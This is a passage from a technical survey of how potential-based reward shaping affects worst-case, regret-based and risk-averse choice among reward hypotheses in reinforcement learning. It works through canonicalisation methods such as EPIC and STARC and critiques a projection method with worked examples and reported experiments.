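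*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) replies that the problem is expecting a single preference order. In its example, a regret minimiser is indifferent between three actions, but strictly prefers one of them to another once the third is removed. No preference order fits this pattern, so the theory has to use a choice function, which lists the acceptable options for each menu. A choice function makes the behaviour easy to describe, but doesn't explain why it would be reasonable.

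A better defence is that maximin has a comparable fault. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) notes that maximin expected utility violates independence, the axiom about risks that the agent cannot affect. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes independence among its axioms for minimax regret. In the earlier example, an even chance of never getting to act reversed a maximin agent's choice between A and S. The same chance halves every regret, so a regret minimiser chooses S with or without that chance.

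Menu dependence also exempts minimax regret from Milnor's theorem. Minimax regret meets the theorem's other conditions, so if it ranked policies the same way on every menu, it would reduce to the plain sum and no longer guard against the worst case. Menu dependence is still a defect, since adding D gives the agent no new information about A or S. But a designer can inspect the available policies, which is easier than finding a shaping term hidden in a learned reward.

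### Regret in preference learning

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, use regret to model how people compare fragments of behaviour. They consider a maximum-entropy agent with optimal policy π*. Every reward that makes π* optimal has the form

r(s, a) = α log π*(a|s) + β(s) − γE[β(s′)],

where α is the weight on unpredictability and β can be any function of the state. The β terms amount to shaping with the potential −β. The regret of an action is V*(s) − Q^π(s, a). Here V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from s, and Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following π, the policy that produced the fragment. Both contain β(s), which cancels to leave

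α[D(s, a) − log π*(a|s)],

where D(s, a) measures how far π departs from π* after the action. Cho and colleagues therefore argue that regret eliminates the state-dependent ambiguity "by definition".

The cancellation is correct, but α remains, so the question of scale does too. The method also does not recover the hidden β. If people judge fragments by regret, their comparisons contain no information about β. Skalse and colleagues showed that comparisons between fragments could in principle determine every reward, but their result assumes that people judge by total reward.

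In simulated robot-arm tasks, Cho and colleagues trained on fragments from policies of differing skill. With one comparison per fragment, their method beat the closest alternative, contrastive preference learning, on all six tasks. On bin picking, their method succeeded 83.8 per cent of the time and contrastive preference learning 18.0 per cent. The improvement can't come from removing β, because contrastive preference learning scores actions by their advantage under the optimal policy, from which β also cancels. Cho and colleagues attribute the improvement to knowing which policy produced each fragment. They generated the preference labels from estimated regret, without human judges, so the experiments don't test whether people compare behaviour by regret.

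## The view that equivalent rewards should be reduced to one representative

A fixed reference policy and regret both cancel shaping when the agent compares policies. A designer can instead remove shaping from the rewards before planning begins. Rewards that differ only by shaping form a class, and a fixed rule can pick one member of each class as its canonical representative. If the designer replaces every hypothesis with its representative, the original R₁ and the shaped R₁ become the same reward, so the agent can't treat them differently.

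The rule for choosing a representative sets the level of each hypothesis, and different rules can lead a maximin agent to different policies. So this view still seems to involve an awkward choice, as the other views do, although it doesn't require naming a reference policy or finding the best policy under each hypothesis.

### Removing shaping before measuring scale

The method comes from research on measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It begins by replacing each reward R with

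C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, u, y) − R(s, u, y) − γR(x, u, y)],

where u is a random action and x and y are independent random states, all drawn from distributions that the user chooses. If R contains shaping with the potential Φ, the term R(s, a, s′) contributes −Φ(s), and the average of −R(s, u, y) contributes +Φ(s). The two parts that depend on s′ cancel in the same way, and the last term removes the constant that remains.

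EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive factor have distance zero. In a task where an agent accelerates along a line, the EPIC distance between such pairs was less than 0.001. A method that correlated the returns of whole episodes, without removing shaping, gave a distance of 0.56 for one equivalent pair.

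Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, turned this into a general method that canonicalises each reward, divides it by a measure of its size, and then measures the distance between the results. Their canonical form also removes differences that come from moving reward among an action's possible outcomes. They prove that a STARC distance is small exactly when optimising one reward in place of the other can do little harm, relative to the range of policy values. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, while that of a STARC distance with the same measure of size was 0.856. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also treats invariance to shaping as crucial for comparing rewards directly.

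The order of the steps matters. In the three-route example, dividing each hypothesis by its largest absolute reward before removing shaping changed the minimax-regret choice, and it can also change which route a risk-neutral agent picks. The divisor for R₂ is always 10, but the divisor for R₁ depends on its potential at s₀:

| Potential on R₁ | Rewards of A, B, S under R₁ | Divisor | Gap between A and B | Best posterior mean |
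|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 0, 6 | 10 | 1.0 | S |
| 5 | 5, −5, 1 | 5 | 2.0 | A |
| 8 | 2, −8, −2 | 8 | 1.25 | S |
| 1,000 | −990, −1,000, −994 | 1,000 | 0.01 | B |

A risk-neutral agent ignores offsets, but if the designer divides the reward before canonicalising it, an offset changes the reward's scale. Canonicalising afterwards removes the offset but leaves the wrong scale. If the designer canonicalises first, all four versions of R₁ become the same reward and get the same divisor.

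Correlating returns before reducing the rewards to their representatives fails in a similar way when episodes begin in different states. If two unrelated rewards have the same very large potential at one of two start states, nearly all the variation in both returns comes from the start state, and the returns correlate almost perfectly. If the potentials have opposite signs, the correlation approaches −1.

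EPIC normalises in the right order, but its guarantee still depends on the size of the raw reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that if two rewards are close, the best policy for one loses little under the other. Their bound on this loss is proportional to the Euclidean norm of the raw reward, and shaping can make that norm arbitrarily large without changing the loss. Skalse and colleagues therefore state their bounds in terms of the gap between the best and worst policy values. The STARC recipe can also divide by this gap.

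### Each remedy is a choice of potential

STARC's most practical canonical form starts from any fixed policy π_ref. Let Vᵢ(s) be the value of following π_ref from state s under hypothesis i. The rule shapes the hypothesis with Vᵢ as the potential,

Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s),

and then averages over the next state, which doesn't affect policy values. If someone has already shaped Rᵢ with Φᵢ, then Vᵢ is lower by exactly Φᵢ, so the result is the same.

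The average of Vᵢ over start states is Jᵢ(π_ref), so the value of a policy π under the canonical reward is

Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π_ref).

This is the score from the reference-policy view. A maximin agent that plans with these canonical rewards is therefore doing relative maximin.

Minimax regret comes from using the optimal values Vᵢ*(s) as the potential instead. Optimal values are not linear in the reward, so this rule does not meet Skalse and colleagues' definition of a canonicalisation, which requires linearity. It still picks one representative from each class, because shaping also lowers Vᵢ* by Φᵢ.

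EPIC's formula has the same structure. Its potential turns out to be

Fᵢ(s) = E[Rᵢ(s, u, y)] + (γ/(1 − γ)) E[Rᵢ(x, u, y)].

This is the value, starting from s, of an agent that acts at random in a world where each next state is also random, whatever the action.

| Potential used to shape hypothesis i | Value of π afterwards | Maximin then becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Jᵢ(π) | Absolute maximin |
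| Value of π_ref | Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π_ref) | Relative maximin |
| Optimal value | −Regᵢ(π) | Minimax regret |
| EPIC's potential | Jᵢ(π) − E[Fᵢ(s₀)] | Comparison with a random agent in a random world |

Every potential in the table except the zero potential removes hidden shaping. But each of the other three also sets a new offset for every hypothesis, and the designer needs a reason to prefer one set of offsets to another.

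EPIC's offsets are hard to defend for this purpose because they depend on transitions that can't happen. Suppose we treat the absorbing states in the three-route example as one state, set γ = 0.9 and draw states and actions uniformly. If R₁ assigns 3 more than R₂ to the impossible transition from s₀ back to itself, whichever route the agent takes, the offset of R₁ rises by 8.25 relative to R₂, and a maximin agent that must choose a single route switches from S to A. Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions on purpose, because these transitions may become possible in a new environment. But a learned reward may assign them badly wrong values, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out.

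The 2022 method, DARD, uses more realistic next states. Skalse and colleagues object that its output generally differs from the original reward by more than shaping, and that it's unclear whether the two rewards rank policies the same way. This makes the output unsuitable as a reward for planning.

The choice of canonical form matters much less for measuring distances. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two STARC distances agree up to constant factors. Maximin has no similar guarantee, and changing the canonical form can completely change the chosen policy.

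### Projecting an uncertainty set

Liu and colleagues, in their paper on behaviour-discriminative shaping, apply canonical representatives directly to worst-case planning. In their setting an adversary searches an uncertainty set U for the reward that is worst for the current policy. Since U usually contains many shaped copies of the same reward, they expect the adversary to waste effort moving between copies. They replace U with the projected set

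U_core = {Proj(r) : r in U},

where Proj maps each reward to its canonical representative.

The smaller set can be much easier to search. In one calculation, the possible rewards for two actions form a narrow diagonal strip. Finding the worst reward to within 0.001 takes about 16,000 trials in the strip and about 20 after projection.

Their Theorem 3.3 states that the projection costs nothing:

min over r in U of J(π, r) = min over r in U_core of J(π, r), for every policy π.

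The proof uses the fact that Proj(r) differs from r only by shaping. Under the paper's convention that the potential averages zero over start states, each reward gives π the same value as its representative, so the two minima are equal.

They also require Proj to send r and every shaped copy of r to the same representative, whatever the potential. Suppose a copy r′ has a potential that averages 8 over start states. By the proof, r′ and r both give π the value that their shared representative gives it, so J(π, r′) = J(π, r). But shaping makes J(π, r′) equal to J(π, r) − 8. No projection can meet both requirements, so any projection must either change the level of some rewards or leave hidden offsets in place.

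Their own two-action example shows how much this matters. An agent in state s₁ chooses between two actions, both of which lead to s₂. The actions earn r₁ and r₂, and each can be anything from 0 to 1. Because both actions lead to the same state, shaping adds the same number to both rewards and leaves the difference Δ = r₁ − r₂ alone. Liu and colleagues suggest two possible representatives, (Δ, 0) and (Δ/2, −Δ/2), with Δ between −1 and 1. If p is the probability of the first action and these two rewards are the only ones that count, the worst cases are:

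| Uncertainty set | Value | Worst case | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂ | 0 | Any p |
| Representatives (Δ, 0) | pΔ | −p | The second action, p = 0 |
| Representatives (Δ/2, −Δ/2) | (2p − 1)Δ/2 | −\|2p − 1\|/2 | A coin toss, p = 1/2 |

According to the theorem, all three worst cases should be the same for every p. Instead, the original objective ranks all policies equally, and each projection selects a different one. Setting the second reward to zero makes the second action the reference policy, while centring the rewards makes a coin toss the reference.

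Rewards after the first step could restore the equality. Suppose the agent stays in s₂ forever and the potential at s₁ is zero, as the convention requires. Subtracting r₂ from both first-step rewards then requires a potential of −r₂/γ at s₂. With this potential, shaping adds (1 − γ)r₂/γ on every later step, for a total discounted value of r₂. Including this total brings the value back to pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂ and the worst case back to 0. But the later rewards depend on r₂, so the adversary again has two numbers to choose, and the projection hasn't made the set smaller.

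Liu and colleagues also consider a bandit, a problem with a single state in which the agent chooses among the same actions at every step. They prove that projection removes exactly one dimension from the space of rewards. Every shaping term here is a constant, (γ − 1)Φ(s), so the removed dimension is the offset. Because the only state is also the start state, any nonzero shaping term breaks the convention that Theorem 3.3 needs.

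### The projection in the MiniGrid experiment

Liu and colleagues test the max-min problem directly in MiniGrid, a small gridworld where the agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. The agent loses 0.01 per step and gets 1 for reaching the goal, and γ is 0.99. The adversary can change the rewards by a vector of Euclidean length at most 5.

They describe the projection with two formulas that they call equivalent. One subtracts the shaping term closest to the reward among those whose potential is zero at the start. The other removes every component of the reward that lies in the space of shaping terms. They introduce the start condition only to make the potential unique, but when γ is below 1 it already is. A potential whose shaping terms are all zero would need Φ(s) = γΦ(s′) on every transition, and in a finite environment that forces it to be zero everywhere. So the start condition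 excludes some real shaping, and the formulas give different projections. (With γ = 1, a constant potential adds nothing, and the condition would be harmless.)

The formula that removes all shaping changes the objective in a way we can work out. As before, let d_π list the discounted number of times that π takes each action in each state. The original worst case is J₀(π) − ε‖d_π‖, where J₀ is the value under the base reward r and ε is the adversary's budget. Discounted visits to a state always equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. This makes the part of d_π that lies in the shaping directions the same for every policy. Call it w. The projected worst case is then

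J₀(π) − w·r − ε‖d_π − w‖.

If no entry of w is negative, w is the visit list of some policy, and the projected problem is relative maximin with that policy as the reference.

In a bandit with two actions, w corresponds to the policy that tosses a coin at every step. Suppose the base rewards are 1.2 and 0 and the budget is 1. Per step, the original objective gives 0.2 for always taking the first action and about −0.11 for tossing a coin. The projected objective gives about −0.11 for always taking the first action and 0 for tossing a coin, so the agent switches to tossing a coin.

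This also changes how to interpret the MiniGrid results. Over 300 rounds, with 20 adversary steps in each, the projected method reached a substantially higher worst-case return than the standard one. A persistent share of the standard adversary's updates lay in shaping directions, while the projected adversary's share was near zero. Liu and colleagues attribute the standard adversary's share to noise and step sizes, arguing that the expected gradient in shaping directions is zero. But it is zero only for potentials that average zero over start states. The exact gradient of the return with respect to the rewards is d_π, and its shaping part is w, which isn't zero. A noiseless adversary would still use part of its updates to lower the overall level of the reward, because doing so lowers the return.

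The higher worst-case return is also hard to interpret. If each method's return was measured against its own adversary, as the description suggests, the two curves reflect different levels and penalties. A fairer test would evaluate both final policies against the same set of rewards.

### What the larger experiments show about learning

In the larger tasks, Liu and colleagues avoid the adversary by maximising the ordinary value plus a regulariser, which is equivalent for some uncertainty sets. The regulariser is either the policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy, measured by the KL divergence. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

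1. Collect episodes with the current policy.
2. Train a neural network Φ so that the rewards become small, by the uncertainty set's own measure, once its shaping terms are subtracted.
3. Subtract those shaping terms from the rewards in the collected episodes.
4. Update the policy on the new rewards with PPO, including the regulariser.

A small penalty also pushes the potential towards zero at start states.

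Subtracting shaping changes the regularised objective by the same amount for every policy, so with exact planning the baseline and the projected method would choose the same policy. Any difference between them must come from learning, where reward shaping has been useful.

The differences were large. These are average returns under the original reward in five simulated robot tasks from the MuJoCo suite, over five training runs:

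| Task | Entropy: baseline | Entropy: projected | KL: baseline | KL: projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 | 3,215 | 2,882 | 3,249 |
| Walker2d | 2,862 | 3,386 | 2,677 | 3,577 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387 | 1,626 | 1,583 | 3,288 |
| Humanoid | 463 | 506 | 373 | 418 |
| Reacher | −5.98 | −4.88 | −5.88 | −5.17 |

The method also improved results by 12 to 38 per cent in two Atari games and a task with a robot hand. It typically added 10 to 30 minutes to training.

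Liu and colleagues also corrupted the reward during training. In the walking and running tasks, they added a random bonus whenever the reward was zero or negative, so that moving backwards could be rewarded, and then evaluated the policies under the original reward. With an average bonus of 3 and the entropy regulariser, the projected method raised the return from 1,187 to 2,288 in Hopper and from −260 to −188 in Walker2d. These tests measure how well a policy performs after training on one kind of corrupted reward, but not whether an agent chooses well between hypotheses with different offsets.

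The most informative ablation starts from the projected reward in Walker2d and gradually adds back the shaping that the method had removed:

| Share of shaping added back | Return |
|---|---|
| 0 | −188 |
| 0.25 | −197 |
| 0.5 | −207 |
| 0.75 | −252 |
| 1 | −260 |

If the shaping terms cancel as they should, all five rewards rank policies identically. The steady decline is then good evidence that the form of a reward affects how well PPO learns, but it can't be evidence that the projected objective is better.

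Liu and colleagues also varied the rule for choosing the potential. In the same Walker2d test, a potential given by a network with random, untrained weights reached −226, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±37, and one fitted by ordinary least squares reached −199. The random potential did worse than the baseline in HalfCheetah and Humanoid, so arbitrary shaping doesn't reliably improve results.

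It is less clear what the main version of the method learns. With the entropy regulariser, its published training loss adds up, over the steps of an episode,

γᵗ log ∫ exp(r(s_t, a) − [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)]) da.

The term in square brackets uses the next state recorded in the episode, so it doesn't depend on the action a and can move outside the integral. Over an episode of T steps, these terms telescope to Φ(s₀) − γᵀΦ(s_T). Apart from the penalties that keep the network small, the loss therefore trains the potential only at the first and last states, and its values at the states in between depend on how the network generalises.

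By this formula, the number of actions sampled to estimate the integral shouldn't affect the potential either. But Liu and colleagues found that their method could do worse than the baseline when it used only four samples, especially in Hopper. Their code may compute something different from the published loss.

The least-squares version doesn't have this problem, because its loss depends on the potential at every state visited. Under corrupted rewards, its average return was higher than the baseline's in all five MuJoCo tasks with both regularisers, though some of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. These results are clearer evidence that removing shaping can help PPO learn.

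## Does fixing the start state remove the dependence?

"Fixing the start state" can mean either of two operations, and neither makes the levels of different hypotheses comparable. The offset of hypothesis i is the average of Φᵢ over start states, so if every run begins in a single, known state s₀, the offset reduces to Φᵢ(s₀).

Conditioning on the start state means comparing policies only on runs that begin at s₀. Shaping then subtracts the same number, Φᵢ(s₀), from every return under hypothesis i. This number is unknown, and each hypothesis has its own.

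Pinning means requiring Φᵢ(s₀) = 0 for any added shaping, which prevents the shaping from changing any value at s₀. The requirement covers only the added terms, so it doesn't establish whether the reward had the right level before the shaping was added.

### Conditioning leaves one unknown number per hypothesis

Fixing the start state changes very little for maximin over policy values, because shaping subtracts the same number from every policy either way. Suppose the garden robot starts half the time at the gate and half the time in the street, and R₂ carries a potential of −5 at the gate and −7 in the street. Every policy's value under R₂ is then 6 too high. If the robot always starts at the gate, every value is 5 too high.

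Skalse and colleagues call a potential k-initial if it equals k at every start state. They prove that, ignoring unreachable transitions, two rewards give returns that differ by the constant k on every run from a start state exactly when the rewards differ by k-initial shaping. This is why comparisons between whole runs could not determine the offset k. With N hypotheses there are N unknown offsets, k₁ to k_N. A shift shared by all hypotheses does not change which policy maximin or CVaR selects, so only the N − 1 differences between the offsets matter, and conditioning on s₀ does not determine any of them.

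### What a shared start distribution guarantees

A recent theorem may seem to promise more. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for how well a reward function matches a person's preferences. The person ranks some trajectories, or probability distributions over trajectories, and the reward ranks the same items by expected return. If there are no ties, the score is

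(P − Q)/(P + Q),

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. In their example, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes one time in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, while most people would prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, and the score is about 0.67.

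Such a score should not change when someone shapes the reward. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, over an infinite horizon, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two trajectory distributions if and only if they have the same start-state distribution. If they do, shaping subtracts the same expected start-state potential from both returns, so the order stays the same. If they don't, a suitable potential can reverse the order. The proof gives the same positive potential to every state that is a more likely start under the higher-ranked distribution, and zero to all other states. Shaping then lowers the higher return more than the lower one, and if the potential is large enough, this difference exceeds the original gap between them.

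In the garden example, crossing the lawn under R₁ is worth 9 to a robot that always starts at the gate and 8.55 to one that starts in the street half the time. The first robot's value is 0.45 higher and its probability of starting at the gate is 0.5 higher, so any potential above 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 at the gate reverses the order. For example, a potential of 1 lowers the first value to 8 and the second to 8.05.

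The theorem matters in practice to anyone collecting rankings. When Muslimani and colleagues prepared trajectories for a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, they used a single start state because shaping could otherwise have changed the score. Participants compared pairs of reward functions and picked the one that trained the better policy 93 per cent of the time when they saw the score, and 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards.

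This is good evidence that the score helps people choose one reward, but planning with several is a different problem. The theorem and the results of Skalse and colleagues concern whether a reward and its shaped copy put trajectories in the same order, whereas maximin also compares a policy's value under R₁ with its value under R₂. In the three-route example, every run begins at s₀, so the theorem fully applies. R₁ ranks the routes A, S, B and R₂ ranks them B, S, A, so the score between the two hypotheses is −1. Shaping R₁ with a potential of 8 at s₀ leaves the score at −1 but makes the maximin agent switch from S to A. No statistic that depends only on how each hypothesis orders the routes could detect this change.

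### Pinning restricts changes and leaves the level alone

In the three-route example, pinning rules out all shaping. The routes end in absorbing states that give no reward, and shaping keeps their reward at zero only if their potential is zero. That leaves only the potential at s₀ to choose, and pinning sets it to zero as well.

The start-state convention of Liu and colleagues is a rule of this kind. Under this convention, an agent that receives the shaped R₁ still takes A. Fixing the potential at the start state also prevents a repair, because a designer who came to suspect the shaped version could restore the original only by adding a potential of −8 at s₀.

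Evidence can fix a level in a stronger sense. Skalse and colleagues show that any shaping that cannot be detected from exact returns also has zero potential at the start states, but in their result the zero is relative to the true reward, because the observed returns include the level.

### Where a fixed start state does help

Fixing the start state does remove the dependence for a risk-averse agent with a single known reward, which is the setting of risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. The tail there consists of the runs with the lowest returns. In the earlier sections, CVaR instead averaged over the worst reward hypotheses, after J had averaged out the randomness of the environment.

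If every run begins at s₀, shaping lowers every return by Φ(s₀), so every policy's CVaR also falls by Φ(s₀) and the ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds with several start states if the potential is equal at all of them.

With unequal potentials, the ranking can change. Let x and y be equally likely start states. At x the agent chooses between a sure 4 and an even gamble on 0 and 10, and from y it always gets 3. Someone then adds shaping with Φ(x) = 20 and Φ(y) = 0:

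| Reward | Choice at x | Returns from x | Return from y | Mean | CVaR of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sure option | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Original | Gamble | 0 or 10 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Shaped | Sure option | −16 | 3 | −6.5 | −16 |
| Shaped | Gamble | −20 or −10 | 3 | −6 | −15 |

The mean falls by 10 for both options, as the policy-invariance theorem requires, but the CVaR ranking reverses. Under the original reward, the gamble's worst half consists of the runs that return 0 and half of the runs from y, so its CVaR is 1.5. Under the shaped reward, every run from x is worse than every run from y, so the runs from x make up the worst half and CVaR equals their mean return. Shaping has therefore made the agent risk-neutral at x, and it gambles because an average of 5 is better than a certain 4.

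The agent prefers the gamble whenever Φ(x) exceeds Φ(y) by more than 5. If Φ(x) is at least 3 below Φ(y), runs from y make up the entire tail, so the agent is indifferent between the options at x.

An agent with random starts, such as a language model for which each prompt is a start state, can avoid the problem by computing CVaR separately for each start and averaging the results. The sure option then scores 3.5 and the gamble 1.5, and shaping lowers both scores by 10. But this changes the objective, which still guards against bad luck after the start but no longer against starting in the worse state.

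Fixing the start state does not remove the dependence when there are several hypotheses, even for CVaR. The three routes share a start state, and the offset of 8 on R₁ still put A ahead of S.

### Replanning at a later state

Many agents replan as they go. Skalse and Abate suggest thinking of a potential as a credit assigned to each state, so that any run beginning in state s loses Φ(s). When an agent replans at a later state s_t, the offset is therefore Φᵢ(s_t), which a condition on Φᵢ(s₀) does not limit.

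Suppose an agent at s₀ can take route A, which is worth 10 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, or walk to a junction m. At m it can take the safe route S, which is worth 6 under both hypotheses, or walk back to s₀. Walking in either direction earns nothing. Let γ = 0.9, and let the agent choose without randomising. From s₀, walking to m and taking S is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 under both hypotheses, so a maximin agent walks to m. At m, going back for A is worth 9 under R₁ but 0 under R₂, so the agent takes S as planned.

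Suppose R₁ is shaped with a potential of 8 at m and 0 everywhere else, including s₀. The step to m gains 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the step away from m loses 8, which discounts to 7.2. These cancel, so no value at s₀ changes and the agent still sets off for m. But when it replans at m, S is worth −2 under R₁ and 6 under R₂, while going back for A is worth 1 and 0. Going back has the better worst case, so the agent returns to s₀, where it prefers S again, and it moves back and forth forever. By the original rewards, it earns nothing under either hypothesis, although it could have had a guaranteed 5.4.

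This is consistent with the usual assurance about loops. Bahrpeyma points out that single steps around a loop may carry positive shaping rewards, but their discounted sum is the same for every policy from a given start, so no policy can raise its return by looping. None of the agent's plans contains a loop, and each would end within two steps, but the agent loops because it changes its plan at both states.

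Studying R₁ alone would not reveal the danger. Skalse and Abate note that if every state is reachable, two rewards that rank policies the same way for one start distribution do so for every start distribution. R₁ and its shaped copy therefore rank policies the same way from s₀, from m and from any mixture of the two. Exact returns for every run from s₀ would not distinguish them either, because the potential is zero at s₀, so the designer would need returns for runs that begin at m.

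### Which remedies survive a new start state

Fixing the potential at every state where the agent might plan would prevent further shaping from causing such reversals. If the agent might plan at any state, this rules out shaping altogether, and the levels already in the hypotheses remain unchanged.

Scoring policies by regret or against a reference policy works better, as long as the agent recalculates the values it subtracts. In the table, R₁ is shaped as above, and the reference policy walks to m and takes S. Each pair gives the scores under R₁ and R₂.

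| What the agent compares at m | Take S | Go back for A | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from m | −2, 6 | 1, 0 | Go back |
| Values from m, minus the reference's values at s₀ | −7.4, 0.6 | −4.4, −5.4 | Go back |
| Values from m, minus the reference's values at m | 0, 0 | 3, −6 | Take S |
| Values from m, minus the best values at s₀ | −12, 0.6 | −9, −5.4 | Go back |
| Values from m, minus the best values at m | −3, 0 | 0, −6 | Take S |
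| Discounted total since leaving s₀ | 5.4, 5.4 | 8.1, 0 | Take S |

The potential at m is contained in the values at m but not in those at s₀, so subtracting the values at s₀ cannot cancel it. Likewise, if the whole start distribution changes, for example when a robot trained to start at the gate has to start from the street, the designer has to subtract the reference's values, or the best values, averaged over the new start states.

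Canonical rewards built from a reference policy remove hidden shaping for any start distribution, because they subtract the reference policy's value at every state. This requires a complete policy, which a recorded demonstration or a list of feature totals does not supply.

The last row of the table uses no reference. After t steps, shaping has added γᵗΦᵢ(s_t) − Φᵢ(s₀) to the discounted reward collected so far, and it subtracts γᵗΦᵢ(s_t) from the reward still to come. The total changes by −Φᵢ(s₀), as it did when the agent first planned. An agent that keeps a running total under each hypothesis is therefore unaffected by the potentials of later states. Keeping such a total is already standard for CVaR over returns because, as *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, the optimal policy depends only on the return accrued so far. But the running total helps only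 within an episode. If a new episode begins at m, the agent has collected nothing and faces the full offset of 8.

An agent can change its plan for reasons unrelated to shaping. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that under risk-sensitive objectives, part of an optimal policy may not be optimal on its own. The earlier maximin agent that dropped its plan when it learned that it could act is an example. It had collected no reward by then, so keeping a running total of reward would not have made it stick to its plan.

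## Does comparing returns at equal horizons remove the dependence?

Comparing returns at equal horizons means summing each policy's rewards over the same number of steps, T. This prevents a constant added to every reward from favouring policies that take longer. It does not make return levels comparable across reward hypotheses, and stopping at step T leaves a shaping term that would vanish over an infinite horizon.

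### What shaping adds after T steps

The shaping terms cancel along a finite run as they do along an infinite one, except that nothing removes the potential of the last state. Let Jᵢ(π, T) be the expected discounted reward that π collects in T steps under hypothesis i. Shaping with the potential Φᵢ changes it to

Jᵢ(π, T) + γᵀE[Φᵢ(s_T)] − E[Φᵢ(s₀)],

where s_T is the state in which the run stops. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives this identity for single runs and points out that the agent's actions affect the last state but not the first. The end term can therefore change which policy is best under a single hypothesis.

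In his example, an agent chooses between two goals, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. The potential is 1,000 at the worthless goal, 10 at the other and 0 at the start. If the run stops on arrival, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the worthless goal and 100 + 10γ for the other, so the agent prefers the worthless goal whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. Both runs last one step, so comparing returns at equal horizons doesn't prevent this.

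The offset between hypotheses also remains. Routes A, B and S each take one step, so the agent was already comparing them at equal horizons when a potential of 8 at s₀ changed its choice from S to A.

Within one hypothesis, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies compare if their returns cover equal horizons. Adding b to every reward adds b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to every T-step return, or bT without discounting. In the garden, when a bonus of 2 per step stopped at the house, the path policy led by 13.52 to 12.8. If both runs last three steps and the robot keeps collecting the bonus while it waits in the house, the bonus adds 5.42 to each return and the lawn policy leads by 14.42 to 13.52. But if only R₁ contains the bonus, its values still rise by 5.42 relative to those of R₂.

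Subtracting a reference policy's T-step return removes the start term but leaves

γᵀ(E[Φᵢ(s_T) under π] − E[Φᵢ(s_T) under π_ref]),

which is zero only if the two policies end in states with the same average potential. Regret has the same problem. With γ = 0.9 in Grześ's example, shaping raises the regret of choosing the better goal from 0 to 791.

The factor γᵀ scales the end term. For γ = 0.99, it is about 0.37 at 100 steps and 0.00004 at 1,000. A potential of 8 in the last state therefore adds about 2.9 to a 100-step return and almost nothing to a 1,000-step one. The same potential in the first state subtracts 8 at any horizon.

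Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, work out how long the horizon must be for shaping to leave the best policy alone. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and potentials between 0 and Φ_max, it is enough that

T > log_γ [Δ / (Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ))],

where Δ is the gap in value between the best policy and the second best. With γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1, potentials up to 8 and a gap of 1, this gives 466 steps. Most of that length is needed because the cut-off also discards later rewards. The shaping term alone falls below 1 after 207 steps. (If policies may randomise, some come arbitrarily close to the best, so the formula is useful only for deterministic ones.)

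### Repairing the end of a run

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping cancels each state's potential on the next transition, but the last state has no next transition. The rule also applies to runs that stop at a time limit. A state where one run stops can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

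Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward of the final transition to zero. This doesn't work, because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the sum and can differ between goals in the same way.

Without discounting, a potential that is equal at all goals also leaves the comparison unchanged, because it adds the same constant to every run that reaches a goal. With discounting, this holds only if the runs have equal lengths. Suppose the house in the garden has a potential of −20 and every other state has 0. If runs stop on arrival, the lawn policy is worth 9 − 16.2 = −7.2 under R₁ and the path policy is worth 8.1 − 14.58 = −6.48, so the path policy ranks higher. If both runs last three steps, the potential lowers both returns by 14.58, and the lawn policy again leads by 0.9.

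The potential can also vary with time. Bahrpeyma's survey restates a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko on shaping terms of the form γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s). Their discounted sum is γᵀΦ_T(s_T) − Φ₀(s₀), so a designer can use any potential during the run and set Φ_T to zero. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) restores guaranteed policy invariance in this way. Bahrpeyma warns that the terms cancel only if the pairs of potentials are consistent, which fails when a learner replays an old transition with the old potential for s and a newer one for s′.

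Demonstrations over a finite horizon can expose a bad end term but not an offset. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, when demonstrators have a fixed horizon, the shaping terms their behavior cannot reveal are those with time-dependent potentials that are zero after the last step. A reward with potentials that differ between final states would change the demonstrator's behavior, so enough data could rule it out. The demonstrations do not constrain the potential at the first step, and its average over start states is the offset.

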